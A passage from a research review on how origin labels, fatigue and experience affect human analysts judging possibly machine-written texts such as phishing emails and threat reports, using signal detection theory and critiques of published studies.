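where k is the odds that an email is benign, divided by how many false alarms a single miss is worth. At odds of 49 to 1, and with a miss worth 49 false alarms, k is 1 and the best criterion is 0. In the live mail of the first example, learning that a machine wrote an email cuts the odds to a third. With a d′ of 1.68, the best criterion falls to about −0.65, provided that the rest of the email is as informative as usual. In the all-synthetic set it stays at 0.

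A reviewer who moved her criterion to −0.65 would catch 93% of machine-written threats, but she would also flag about 43% of harmless machine-written emails. Even a justified use of origin would therefore be hard on employees who let a model write their messages. The 0.45 rise in the table is in the wrong direction for this live mail and is a mistake in the synthetic set.

When analysts make opposite errors, the errors can largely cancel out in the team's averages. Suppose half a team moves its criterion up by 0.45 and the other half moves it down by 0.45. The first half catches about 65% of threats and wrongly flags about 10% of benign texts, while the second catches about 90% and wrongly flags about 35%. The team as a whole catches about 78% of threats and wrongly flags about 22% of benign texts, close to where it started. Anyone checking only these averages would conclude that the label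 had hardly any effect, even though it influenced every analyst's verdicts.

### What professionals made of fabricated threat reports

The security study closest to this question, *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021), asked ten cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters to sort unlabelled texts into real threat intelligence and fabrications. The participants had at least two years of operational experience and averaged 15.

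The researchers made the fakes by training GPT-2, an early language model, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports about hacking groups. They gave it the first sentence of each of 56 real texts, and it generated the rest. One fake described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian. Another, a vulnerability record, named the right product but the wrong version and the wrong kind of attack.

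Each participant sorted 28 real and 28 generated texts into "true" and "fake", without a search engine. No one saw a real text alongside the fake made from it. The participants knew to expect fakes, but nobody told them which texts the model had written.

The participants accepted the fakes as true in 220 of 280 verdicts and rejected real texts as fake in 74 of 280, so 266 of their 560 verdicts (47.5%) were correct. The paper also states an accuracy of 36.8%, which contradicts its own counts. If "fake" is what the participants had to detect, their hit rate was 21% and their false-alarm rate 26%. This gives a d′ of about −0.16, meaning that in effect they couldn't tell fake texts from real ones, and a c of about 0.71, meaning that they leaned strongly towards believing what they read.

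The sample was small, and the 560 verdicts are not independent, because each of the ten participants gave 56 of them. A single credulous participant could therefore noticeably affect the total. Ranade and colleagues report only pooled counts, so readers can't see how much the participants differed. The result may also be out of date, since current models write far better than GPT-2, which would make the fakes harder to spot. However, an analyst at work could have looked up APT41 in a few seconds.

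In this experiment, origin was perfect evidence that a text was fake only because the researchers included no true machine-written texts. An accurate origin label would have given the participants every answer, and they could have rejected the APT41 text without noticing what was wrong with it. At work, the same habit would lead them to reject a correct report that a colleague had drafted with a model.

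### Generated phishing that looks safer than real mail

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five language models use individuals' public Instagram posts to write phishing emails tailored to them. They recruited 70 members of the public in the United States through Prolific, an online research panel, and hid from them that the study was about AI.

Each participant rated five emails, two of which were legitimate emails from the Enron collection. The other three were generated attacks for one group and real spear-phishing emails from an industry database of reported attacks for the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the real attacks an average suspiciousness of 4.44 and the generated ones 2.75. They also rated the generated attacks higher on all eight measures of quality, including natural language and the credibility of the sender.

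More worryingly, the group that saw generated attacks gave the legitimate Enron emails an average rating of 3.11, so it found the attacks *less* suspicious than real business mail. Telling these readers to be more careful would probably not have helped much, because with a lower threshold for suspicion they would have flagged many of the legitimate emails along with the attacks.

The comparison doesn't isolate machine authorship, because the generated emails were also personalised far more often. The researchers' automated assessment classed 75% to 92% of them as personalised, depending on the model, compared with 8.6% of the real attacks. Participants tended to find generated emails less suspicious when they thought them more personalised. A patient human attacker with the same Instagram posts might have done as well. The participants weren't the targets, so they couldn't notice a wrong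 detail about their own lives, and they saw only screenshots without links or personal identifiers. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues add that AI may have partly written some of the "real" attacks.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), fully automated emails were as effective as emails by human experts. Both had a click-through rate of 54%, against 12% for the control emails. The study compared authors, so it can't show how labelling the emails as machine-generated would have changed those rates.

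*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) came a little closer to the question of disclosure. Its 25 participants ranked text messages by how convincing they were, said which ones they would click and explained their choices. The researchers revealed only afterward that AI had written at least one of the messages, and asked which. Ranking the messages before this disclosure was a sensible way to measure how convincing they were, but it means the rankings can't show the effect of labeling a message as AI-written.

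### Tagging machine-written email

If people can't recognise machine-written phishing, software could do it for them. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) suggest automatically tagging emails that a detector classifies as machine-written. Like the "[EXTERNAL]" tag their university already puts on mail from outside, the new tag would prompt recipients to look more closely.

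They made the suggestion after sending simulated phishing emails to about 9,000 university employees, including student workers. The emails appeared to come from inside the university and were not labelled as human- or machine-written. Model-written emails worked about as well overall as those written by communications professionals, and better when the topic was a current event. IT and information security staff were no less likely to click the link than other recipients. Of the 201 who received an email, 27 clicked (13.4%, compared with 11.5% of all recipients), although a gap this small could be chance.

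Bethany and colleagues briefly tested whether software could tell which emails to tag, using 5,000 human-written emails and a machine-written variant of each, but they did not test the tag on readers. Their classifier scored 98 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of machine-written texts it finds with how often its flags are right. They caution that a detector may fail on text from models it was not trained on, and that tags on human-written emails could lead employees to ignore the warning.

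But correct tags may be a bigger problem than wrong ones. In the first example, a tagger that is right 98% of the time about both human and machine authors would tag about 2,200 of the 10,000 emails. Roughly 160 of those tags would be mistakes, on emails that people wrote. Another 1,920 would correctly mark machine-written emails that are harmless, and only about 120 would be on threats. An employee who investigates tagged emails would find nothing wrong with about 95% of them. About 80 threats would arrive untagged, most of them written by people, and she may trust these more than she would if there were no tags.

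A trial of the tag would need realistic mail to show any of this. If researchers added accurate tags to the emails that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues showed their first group, every tagged email would be an attack, because the harmless emails came from Enron and predate language models. Readers would soon learn to trust the tag completely, and it would look far more useful than it could be in an ordinary inbox.

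### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly told some security analysts, and not others, that a machine wrote the texts they were judging. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of language models in intelligence and investigative work and found evaluation by human analysts "largely absent". The review wasn't looking for studies of origin labels, so it supports the point only indirectly.

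*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) compares veteran practitioners' ratings with those of an automated evaluator, on material that includes ten reports written by a model. The study was designed to test whether the evaluator agrees with people, not whether labeling a text as machine-generated changes their judgment.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts in a working security operations centre knew that an AI companion had drafted the assessments they were reviewing. They disagreed with it outright on seven tickets, each time closing as benign a ticket the companion had drafted as "malicious". In one case the companion was clearly wrong, because it treated a malware sample mentioned in an alert's reference links as if it had been found on the machine. In the other six, either verdict was plausible.

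The seven reversals all go in the same direction, which may be because the analysts knew the drafts came from a machine. It may also be because the companion calls too many things malicious, in which case the analysts might have overruled a junior colleague just as often. To separate these explanations, someone would have to present the same drafts under a colleague's name. Even that experiment would measure trust in a machine's advice, whereas an analyst who judges a generated email has to decide about the text itself.

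The size and direction of the label effect in security analysts are therefore unknown. Any estimate of how labels affect a retrained detector has to assume miss and false-alarm rates, and should be repeated with the bias in the opposite direction. Studies of tired or experienced reviewers can't measure the effect unless they also vary what the reviewers know about a text's origin.

The missing experiment wouldn't have to be very large. To detect a fall in hits from 80% to 65% with the usual 80% chance of success, researchers would need about 135 verdicts on threats in each group if the verdicts were independent. Verdicts by the same analyst are correlated, so more would be needed. If that correlation were a modest 0.1 and each analyst judged 28 threats, 18 analysts in each group would be enough. They would also have to judge benign texts.

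## How fatigue changes verdicts during a session

An analyst may judge the ninetieth email of her shift differently from the fifth, regardless of what she knows about who wrote it. People use "fatigue" for at least three conditions that could cause this.

An analyst's attention may decline during a long stretch of monotonous work. Psychologists call the resulting fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*. Even when she is wide awake, she may become indifferent because nearly every earlier alarm was false, which is what security staff usually mean by *alert fatigue*. Months of overload may also leave her exhausted, in which case her verdicts would be worse from the start of the day and a short break wouldn't help.

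The table shows what one would expect from each condition. Researchers have tested only parts of it.

| | Misses | False alarms | Speed | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining attention | More | More if she discriminates less well, fewer if she only demands more evidence | Slower reactions | More, if she stops deciding case by case |
| Indifference after false alarms | More | Fewer | Faster, because she stops checking | Long runs of "benign" |
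| Long-term exhaustion | Probably more | Could go either way | Could go either way | Possible from the start of the shift |

### Attention during a long watch

The vigilance decrement was first noticed among radar operators in the Second World War. According to MITRE's *The Watching*, a review of the research, it was greatest when signals were brief, rare, weak and simple. A fraudulent email may be rare, but it stays on the screen as long as the analyst wants, so the decrement may affect analysts less than radar operators.

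Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, tested 24 volunteers on a simulated security task. For 40 minutes they watched columns of network addresses and pressed a key when the newest entry matched an older one. They caught about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. A key press counted only if it came within three seconds, so some misses may have been slow reactions. The groups were also small. The group that saw rare matches at a slow pace had six people, who each saw about four matches per period.

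Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, got a different result with a more realistic task spread over three screens. Performance improved over time when the difficulty stayed at its maximum. It declined when the difficulty rose during the trial, but the harder work, rather than fatigue, could explain that decline.

The 56 participants in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* watched for images that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. They detected fewer of these images over time because their sensitivity (d′) fell and their criterion rose.

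### News readers after thirty items

None of those tasks involved reading prose. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report a similar decline among people judging short news texts. They collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, who used one slider to say whether a person or a machine had written each text and another to say whether it was legitimate or fake. The participants didn't know that six language models had written about 98% of the texts.

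Participants couldn't reliably tell machine-written texts from human ones, and no model was significantly easier to recognise than the others. But if the judgements followed the same proportions as the texts, only about 46 of them concerned human writing, and the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. People who said they were familiar with fake news judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.35 for source and 0.29 for authenticity. Political views made no significant difference. Loth and colleagues sorted participants into "Skeptics", who gave low scores to everything, and "Believers", who trusted most of what they read.

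Loth and colleagues report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". The evidence for the decline is weak. The median participant judged 12 items and three quarters judged 22 or fewer, so the late figures come from a minority who chose to continue. If the more accurate readers left earlier, average accuracy would fall without anyone getting tired. Loth and colleagues give no statistical test of the decline and don't say how many judgements came after the thirtieth item. Their counts are also inconsistent. They say every participant judged at least five items, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, more than twice the total they report.

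The graph of the decline plots average slider scores, not the share of correct answers. A falling score means participants leaned towards "machine" or "fake", and "machine" is nearly always right when 98% of the texts are machine-made. Some participants may have noticed the proportions and adapted to them, as Loth and colleagues acknowledge.

If the drift towards "fake" is real, it is also in the opposite direction to the laboratory result, in which people became less willing to report a target. Late in her session, an analyst would raise more false alarms if she drifted like the news readers, or miss more attacks if she drifted like the laboratory participants. To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow the same analysts from early items to late ones and count both kinds of error.

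### Runs of identical labels

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label, which let them look directly for signs of careless work. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches between March and May.

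Agreement among the three students, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that random labelling would produce. With five labels to choose from, this means that two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. Over the project, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets to 1.7–1.9, mostly because of two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues call this "autopilot" labelling.

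Even a careful annotator produces some runs, because similar tweets sometimes follow one another by chance. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the labels, and the tweets come in random order, the average run is about

1 / (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …))

The released dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of about 1.6 identical labels. A student who came to judge 57% of tweets neutral, 33% negative and 10% positive would average 1.8 even if they read every tweet. The longer runs are therefore consistent with labeling on autopilot but don't prove it.

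The students also sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds between labels in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. But speed was a poor guide to quality. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on, and the largest speedup came well before the sharpest drop in agreement.

Agreement depended most strongly on how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time were in a similar state of mind, and that coursework later forced them to spread the job over more days. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute might also have been sitting together and talking, although the paper describes their work as independent. The students typically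 labelled tweets almost simultaneously in the early batches, so it is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of weeks of repetition.

Nobody had established correct answers for the tweets, so the fall in agreement doesn't show how many labels were wrong. If three tired students had all defaulted to "neutral", their agreement would have risen. Because the project lasted about ten weeks, it is better evidence about waning engagement than about fatigue in the last hour of a shift.

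### Crowd workers who stayed consistent

An older study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline in accuracy over even longer stretches of work. It analysed millions of small image-labelling jobs on Mechanical Turk. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy from start to end went from 97.9% to 96.6% for those describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for those writing questions and answers about images, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for those checking these questions and answers, who also became about 25% faster. Only about 7% of the workers describing images and 2% of those writing questions fell back on stock phrases that would suit almost any picture.

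Hata and colleagues suggest that tired workers stopped or took a break. They contrast this with US Air Force research in which airmen's performance kept deteriorating during long compulsory shifts. But free choice of hours can't be the whole explanation, because the Setswana students' agreement fell even though they also worked at different times and spread their batches over many days.

Being able to quit may matter more than being able to choose one's hours. The students had a fixed set of tweets to finish, while a Mechanical Turk worker could abandon a job at any time. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned workers to a strict or a lenient quality threshold and showed some of them their rating. Of the 267 who could see their rating and had to keep it at 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. When the threshold was 70%, almost all continued. Average accuracy was between 93% and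 95% in every condition, so workers tended to leave rather than change how carefully they worked.

The consistency is partly a result of who stayed, because only 657 of the 2,674 people who described images reached 100 tasks. Hata and colleagues also measured accuracy over each worker's entire time on a job, which was about 23 hours of work for the median long-term describer. If workers made more mistakes at the end of each session, those mistakes would be spread evenly over the 23 hours, and overall accuracy would still look flat.

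The tasks differ too. Deciding whether a caption fits a picture is easier than deciding whether an ironic tweet is negative, and judging an email like the one Dana received is probably harder than either. Someone could settle the question about working hours by randomly assigning people to judge the same texts either on fixed shifts or at times they choose. Until then, the airmen seem a better comparison than the Mechanical Turk workers for an analyst on an eight-hour shift, since she can't go home when her accuracy drops.

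### False alarms in security centres

Much of the research on alert fatigue measures the alerts instead of the analysts. Henze (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets. The best method ranked a real attack above a false alert about 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity. That could spare analysts a lot of work, but it doesn't show how tiredness affects their verdicts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would face many alerts, but leaves running it to future work.

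Ndichu and colleagues include a fall in accuracy since the start of the shift in their definition of alert fatigue, but the only evidence they cite for this fall is analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 25 practitioners, who increasingly feared missing attacks by relying too much on language models. Earlier interview studies reviewed in the paper link burnout to workload, poor support from managers and false alarms, though one found that practitioners didn't see false alarms as a main problem. None of these answers can be used to calculate how often analysts miss attacks.

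Layman and Roden (2023) measured behaviour in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited students and IT staff to play junior analysts, and analysed the results of 51 participants, who each judged 50 alarms. Each alarm concerned an account that had logged in from two distant cities in too short a time to travel between them. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The participants weren't told these proportions or whether their answers were right.

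The median participant in the first group caught 83% of the real attacks, compared with 86% in the second. The average was 78% in the first group and 69% in the second, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real attacks, had a median of 80% in the first group and 33% in the second. Participants in the second group also took about 40% longer.

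Most of the fall in precision follows from the different mix of real attacks and false alarms in the two groups. The reported averages imply that participants escalated about 28% of the false alarms in the first group and 23% in the second. If they had escalated both kinds of alarm in the second group at the first group's average rates, they would have escalated about five real attacks and twelve false alarms. Precision would then have fallen to 31% without any drop in care.

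The second group was slower, although indifference should have made it faster. One of its members reported escalating doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat. Both groups rated the workload about the same. A session of under an hour, with only 50 alarms, may be too short to produce the indifference of someone who has closed thousands of false alerts. Participants sped up during the session, which Layman and Roden say could reflect either learning or fatigue. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced the alarms and software for the experiment, noted that direct measurements of this kind are scarce.

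### Would a tired analyst lean on the label?

A tired analyst might rely more on an origin label, because reading "AI-generated" takes less effort than working out whether a request for payment makes sense. This is a hypothesis, since the studies above didn't vary fatigue and origin labels together. The participants in *Can Humans Tell?* saw no labels, so a label can't have caused their drift towards "fake".

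Indirect evidence makes it plausible that tired analysts rely more on labels, but doesn't show that they do. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who cope with large numbers of poor alerts by skimming them according to severity and trusting the tool's score too much. Layman and Roden cite experiments in which operators who couldn't check an alarm tended to obey all alarms or ignore all of them. The readers of Queneau also decided faster when they had labels.

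Signal detection theory gives a reason why fatigue might increase the label's effect. In live mail, an analyst should give a true label more weight when she gets less from the text. In the earlier example, the label lowered the best criterion by 0.65 for an analyst with a d′ of 1.68. If tiredness reduced her d′ to 1, the label would lower it by 1.10 under the same formula, and she would flag about 73% of harmless machine-written emails instead of 43%.

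In an all-synthetic set, the same tired analyst should keep her criterion at 0 and would then flag 31% of the harmless texts. If she carried over her habit from live mail, she would again flag 73% of them, so fatigue would have turned a modest bias into a large one.

An analyst might take the "synthetic" banner to mean "only a test", in which case tiredness would add to her misses. Or she might stop noticing the banner after the first hour, and the label would then affect her verdicts less.

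An experiment could tell these possibilities apart by randomly assigning both the label and each text's place in the session. Researchers would check whether the gap in verdicts between labelled and unlabelled texts was wider for late items than for early ones. Detecting a 15-point change in that gap would take about 1,080 independent verdicts on threats, four times as many as detecting a 15-point label effect alone. Researchers should also set each analyst's required session length in advance, because if tired participants can leave early, the late verdicts will come mostly from people who tire slowly.

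## What experience improves and what it does not

Two experienced people may have practised different skills. An analyst with ten years in security may never have labelled a training set and may rarely use a language model, while a professional annotator may have labelled a hundred thousand texts without ever seeing a real attack. Researchers also set different thresholds for experience. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) counts anyone with at least a year in a security operations centre as experienced, while the one senior analyst in a study of threat reports had seven years of threat hunting experience.

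### Security, labelling and language models

Nobody seems to have measured how any of these kinds of experience changes the label effect in security analysts. Each could plausibly weaken or strengthen it.

Experience in security helps an analyst judge a message from its text. She knows that fraudsters often announce new bank details by email, so she needs a label less. If her d′ were 2.5, a true "machine-written" label in the live-mail example should lower her criterion by 0.44 rather than 0.65. But she has probably also seen years of phishing simulations from her own firm, and may have learned that "synthetic" means no attacker sent the message.

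Experienced annotators have practice in applying a written definition regardless of how they feel about a text. This makes them more likely to follow a guideline to judge each generated message as if it had arrived in ordinary mail. They also notice patterns in a batch sooner. If every text in the folder "llm_phish_v3" has been phishing so far, they may start labelling texts as phishing because of the folder they are in.

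Familiarity with language models may remove the suspicion that people feel towards something new. It may also let a reader recognise machine text without being told, in which case hiding the label achieves little. (The familiarity that Loth and colleagues linked to accuracy was with fake news, which is something else again.)

### Learning to recognise machine text

Short training did little to help people recognize text written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a model had written each of five stories, news articles or recipes. Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. Another 1,170 workers each received one of three short trainings before judging GPT-3's texts. Accuracy was 52% after written advice, 55% after practice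 texts with explained answers, and 53% after practice with pairs of texts. Only the practice texts with explained answers made a statistically significant difference overall, and their effect was not significant for any single kind of text.

For news articles, the practice texts seem to have made people more likely to call an article machine-written, but hardly better at telling machine-written articles from human ones. They identified 45% of the machine-written articles, up from 37%. The published figures imply that they also called about 40% of the human articles machine-written, up from about 32%.

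Frequent use of language models seems to help far more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge non-fiction articles, half written by journalists and half generated from the same headlines. Four freelancers who didn't use models for writing performed close to chance, identifying 56.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagging about half of the human ones, but still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five who often used models for work such as editing and copywriting identified 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%, without training or feedback. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

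The comparison involves only nine people. The first group of five included one strong reader, and the researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Since these people work with prose, their sensitivity to style may explain part of their success.

If an analyst could do the same with emails, her guesses about origin would help her judge whether an email is a threat. In the live-mail example, a true label tripled the odds of a threat. A guess as reliable as those of the five frequent users would multiply the odds by about 2.7, and one as reliable as those of the other four by only 1.03. Even a frequent user would probably do worse on emails, because most are shorter than articles and offer fewer clues.

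The skill can also go out of date. One of the five identified between 87% and 100% of the machine-written articles in the first three rounds, but then caught only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a model that OpenAI released during the study, and none once the researchers had prompted it to sound more human. The drop didn't show in the majority vote, because the other four still did well. Attackers often try to hide that a model wrote their text. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters were good at spotting survey answers written by models, but the paper suggests that this was mainly because respondents weren't trying to hide it.

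Frequent users also complicate experiments on the label effect. If a team hides the folder name from half of its analysts and those analysts recognise most of the generated texts anyway, both groups know the origin. Their verdicts will hardly differ, and the team may conclude that knowing the origin doesn't matter.

### Junior analysts with a model's suggestions

The most relevant study of security experience is about *indicators of compromise*, the traces of an attack that defenders can search for or block. They include web domains, web addresses (URLs), IP addresses and hashes that identify files. Threat reports contain many of these indicators, but they also mention harmless domains such as github.com, so someone has to tell them apart.

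Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Reliable Indicators*, built a tool called LANCE for this job. It extracts every candidate from a report, and GPT-4o labels each one as an indicator or not and gives a reason. Five junior analysts, all PhD students in cybersecurity, then labeled the candidates in 50 reports, with two juniors on each report. In the first pass they saw no suggestions. In the second, on different reports, they saw LANCE's labels and reasons and corrected what they thought was wrong. In both passes they could use only the report itself.

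If the two juniors and LANCE disagreed about anything in a report, the senior analyst relabelled the whole report.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Threat reports | 25 | 25 |
| Distinct domains and URLs | 508 | 395 |
| Distinct IP addresses and hashes | 407 | 464 |
| Reports with a dispute | 15 | 9 |
| Reports the senior analyst never labelled | 10 | 16 |
| Junior's time per report | baseline | 43% less |

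Froudakis and colleagues conclude that the suggestions also improved the juniors' precision and recall (the hit rate). They infer this indirectly, by comparing the juniors with LANCE on two sets of reports. On the first set, LANCE did about as well as the unaided juniors. Its precision was 1.4% higher overall and 5.3% higher for domains, and its recall was 6.9% higher for URLs. On the second set, the juniors had LANCE's help and beat it on F1, which combines precision and recall.

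Easier reports and practice with the software may account for some of the time saved and some of the missing disputes. The two sets contained different reports. The researchers balanced them for length and for the number and type of indicators, but they counted repeats. When each indicator is counted once, the second set had 22% fewer domains and URLs, which they describe as the harder types. The juniors had also spent a whole pass getting used to the software.

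The scoring is a bigger problem. In the 16 reports that the senior analyst never labelled, the "correct" answer is whatever both juniors and LANCE agreed on, so all three score 100% there by definition. Froudakis and colleagues seem to have recognized this risk. When they compared other language models, they used only the first-pass reports, because the juniors hadn't seen LANCE's labels for those.

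### When agreement comes from anchoring

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. It can produce figures much like LANCE's without any improvement in judgement.

Suppose two juniors and a model each classify 90% of indicators correctly, and their errors are independent. A senior analyst who is never wrong settles each disputed indicator. Now suppose each junior copies the model's suggestion half the time without reading the passage, and judges for herself the other half.

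| | No suggestions | Half copied |
|---|---|---|
| Each junior's true accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Indicators in dispute | 27% | 16% |
| Errors left in the final labels | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Each junior's accuracy against the final labels | 90.1% | 93.0% |

The juniors are no better at the job, though they presumably finish sooner. Yet disputes fall by about two fifths and measured accuracy rises, because all three now make some of the same mistakes. Nobody calls the senior analyst about these shared mistakes, so thirty times as many errors survive. The model's measured accuracy also rises, to 93%.

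Good suggestions would also reduce disputes, so the fall from 15 disputed reports to 9 doesn't show which happened with LANCE, though probably both did. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the same reports to different analysts, some with suggestions and some without, deliberately include some wrong suggestions, and score everyone against answers established beforehand.

One report described legitimate websites that attackers had taken over. LANCE labelled the sites' domains as indicators, while the senior analyst accepted only the full addresses of the malicious pages. Froudakis and colleagues consider both answers defensible, depending on what the labels are for. If two junior analysts had accepted LANCE's labels in a case like this and nothing else in the report was in dispute, nobody would have consulted the senior analyst, and LANCE's labels would have become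 the standard.

Better evidence of anchoring comes from outside security. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label quotes from community conversations by theme. Five people labelled each quote without help, and five others labelled it with suggestions from a model. The suggestions significantly shifted the labels towards the model's. They also raised most groups' confidence but saved no time. In the main experiment, workers took 54 seconds per quote without help and 66 to 91 seconds with it, though the assisted workers had an extra question to answer. The model also scored significantly higher when the researchers tested it against labels that people had made with its help.

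Some workers saw the label "Suggested tags:" above the list, and others saw "Suggested tags from AI:". Both groups found the suggestions about equally helpful and took almost the same time. So people who may rate a text lower for being machine-written don't necessarily think less of a machine's advice. But the themes were a matter of interpretation, and an analyst who can check a domain against the report has less reason to defer to the machine.

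According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely too much on a model, but they reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. LANCE's explanations refer to the wording of the report, so a junior who went back to the passage could check them quickly. The 43% saving in time could mean that juniors checked efficiently or that they stopped checking.

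### Advice to people without expertise

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can make up for missing expertise. None of the participants were professional analysts. Thirty-four people with varied backgrounds judged emails with help from Llama 2, and 24 people who were studying or researching cybersecurity judged network traffic with help from GPT-4.

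| | Precision alone | Precision with model | Recall alone | Recall with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 73% | 77% | 91% | 94% |
| Network intrusions | 73% | 78% | 59% | 75% |

The help was most useful for intrusions, where participants had missed many attacks on their own. But each person judged only six emails or four traffic samples. Everyone in the intrusion task also worked alone before getting help, so practice may explain some of the gain.

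Tariq and colleagues also counted how participants responded to the advice, which is more informative about anchoring than an average. Correct advice turned a wrong answer into a right one 14 times in each task. Wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one 3 times for emails and 5 times for intrusions. Participants kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 8 times for emails and 6 times for intrusions. These counts leave out cases where participants rejected wrong advice, so they don't show how well participants could tell good advice from bad.

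In the phishing task, the odds that a participant followed the model's advice were nearly five times as high when its conclusion was worded firmly. One participant admitted changing an answer easily because they lacked expertise. Professional analysts might be better at resisting such advice, but the experiment can't show this because the two groups did different tasks with different models.

There is some evidence that training helps. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. However, cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, and they get lessons about AI as well as military training. The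 lessons, the military training or the sort of person who becomes a cadet might explain the result.

More experienced people may also grow careless once a tool has served them well. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts who used a model to write detection rules wanted to supervise it rather than hand the job over. But one expert's answer suggested that heavy reliance could eventually lead analysts to accept rules without testing them thoroughly. The study didn't measure whether this happens.

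### One expert as the standard

Many projects treat an experienced person's verdicts as the truth. In *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection*, Gelman and Hastings (2025) had one insider-threat researcher score 385 real employer reviews from the job site Glassdoor. The scale ran from 0 for a critical threat, such as a wish for revenge, to 1 for no apparent risk. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the same reviews.

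The largest gap between the expert's score and the model's was 0.75 for one model and 0.82 for the other. Gelman and Hastings traced most of the widest gaps to the expert, who had scored six reviews wrongly, and had these scored again blind. Two had received a zero because the "cons" field was empty. The other four had first been scored between 0.8 and 0.9, as if they posed almost no risk, and were now scored between 0.35 and 0.47. The largest gaps fell to 0.66 and 0.73.

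These were probably real corrections, but they affected only six reviews. The average gap barely moved, from 0.256 to 0.251 for GPT-4o and from 0.260 to 0.254 for Sonnet. Each of the expert's five risk levels is 0.2 wide, so the models were typically more than one level away from the expert. Part of this gap may come from the instructions. The expert's guide placed neutral reviews at 0.8 or above, while the models' prompt described only the ends of the scale, as "completely negative" and "completely positive". A model could reasonably score a neutral review at 0.5 under those instructions without rating it as riskier than the expert did.

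Rechecking only the disagreements moves the human standard towards the model's answers, even if the expert can't see them. Suppose an expert and a model sort 1,000 reviews into "threat" and "no threat" and agree on 800. If the expert reconsiders only the other 200, agreement can rise but not fall, and any mistakes the two share among the 800 stay in the standard. Tossing a coin for each of the 200 would raise agreement to about 900. If the expert had originally been right about 120 of them, the coin tosses would also leave about 20 more labels wrong than before.

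When reviews are scored on a scale, rescoring could widen a gap, but it will usually narrow the widest ones, because those are where the expert's slips are most likely to be. The expert may also guess why a review has come back and doubt the first score. To find out how many errors remain, Gelman and Hastings would also have needed to have a random sample of the undisputed reviews rescored.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts for what they reveal about their speakers, annotators see the model's answer only after giving their own, so it can't anchor their first judgement. An expert then reviews only the disagreements, and the resulting labels become the reference. The model caught some clues that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, but any clue that both missed would have stayed out of the reference labels.

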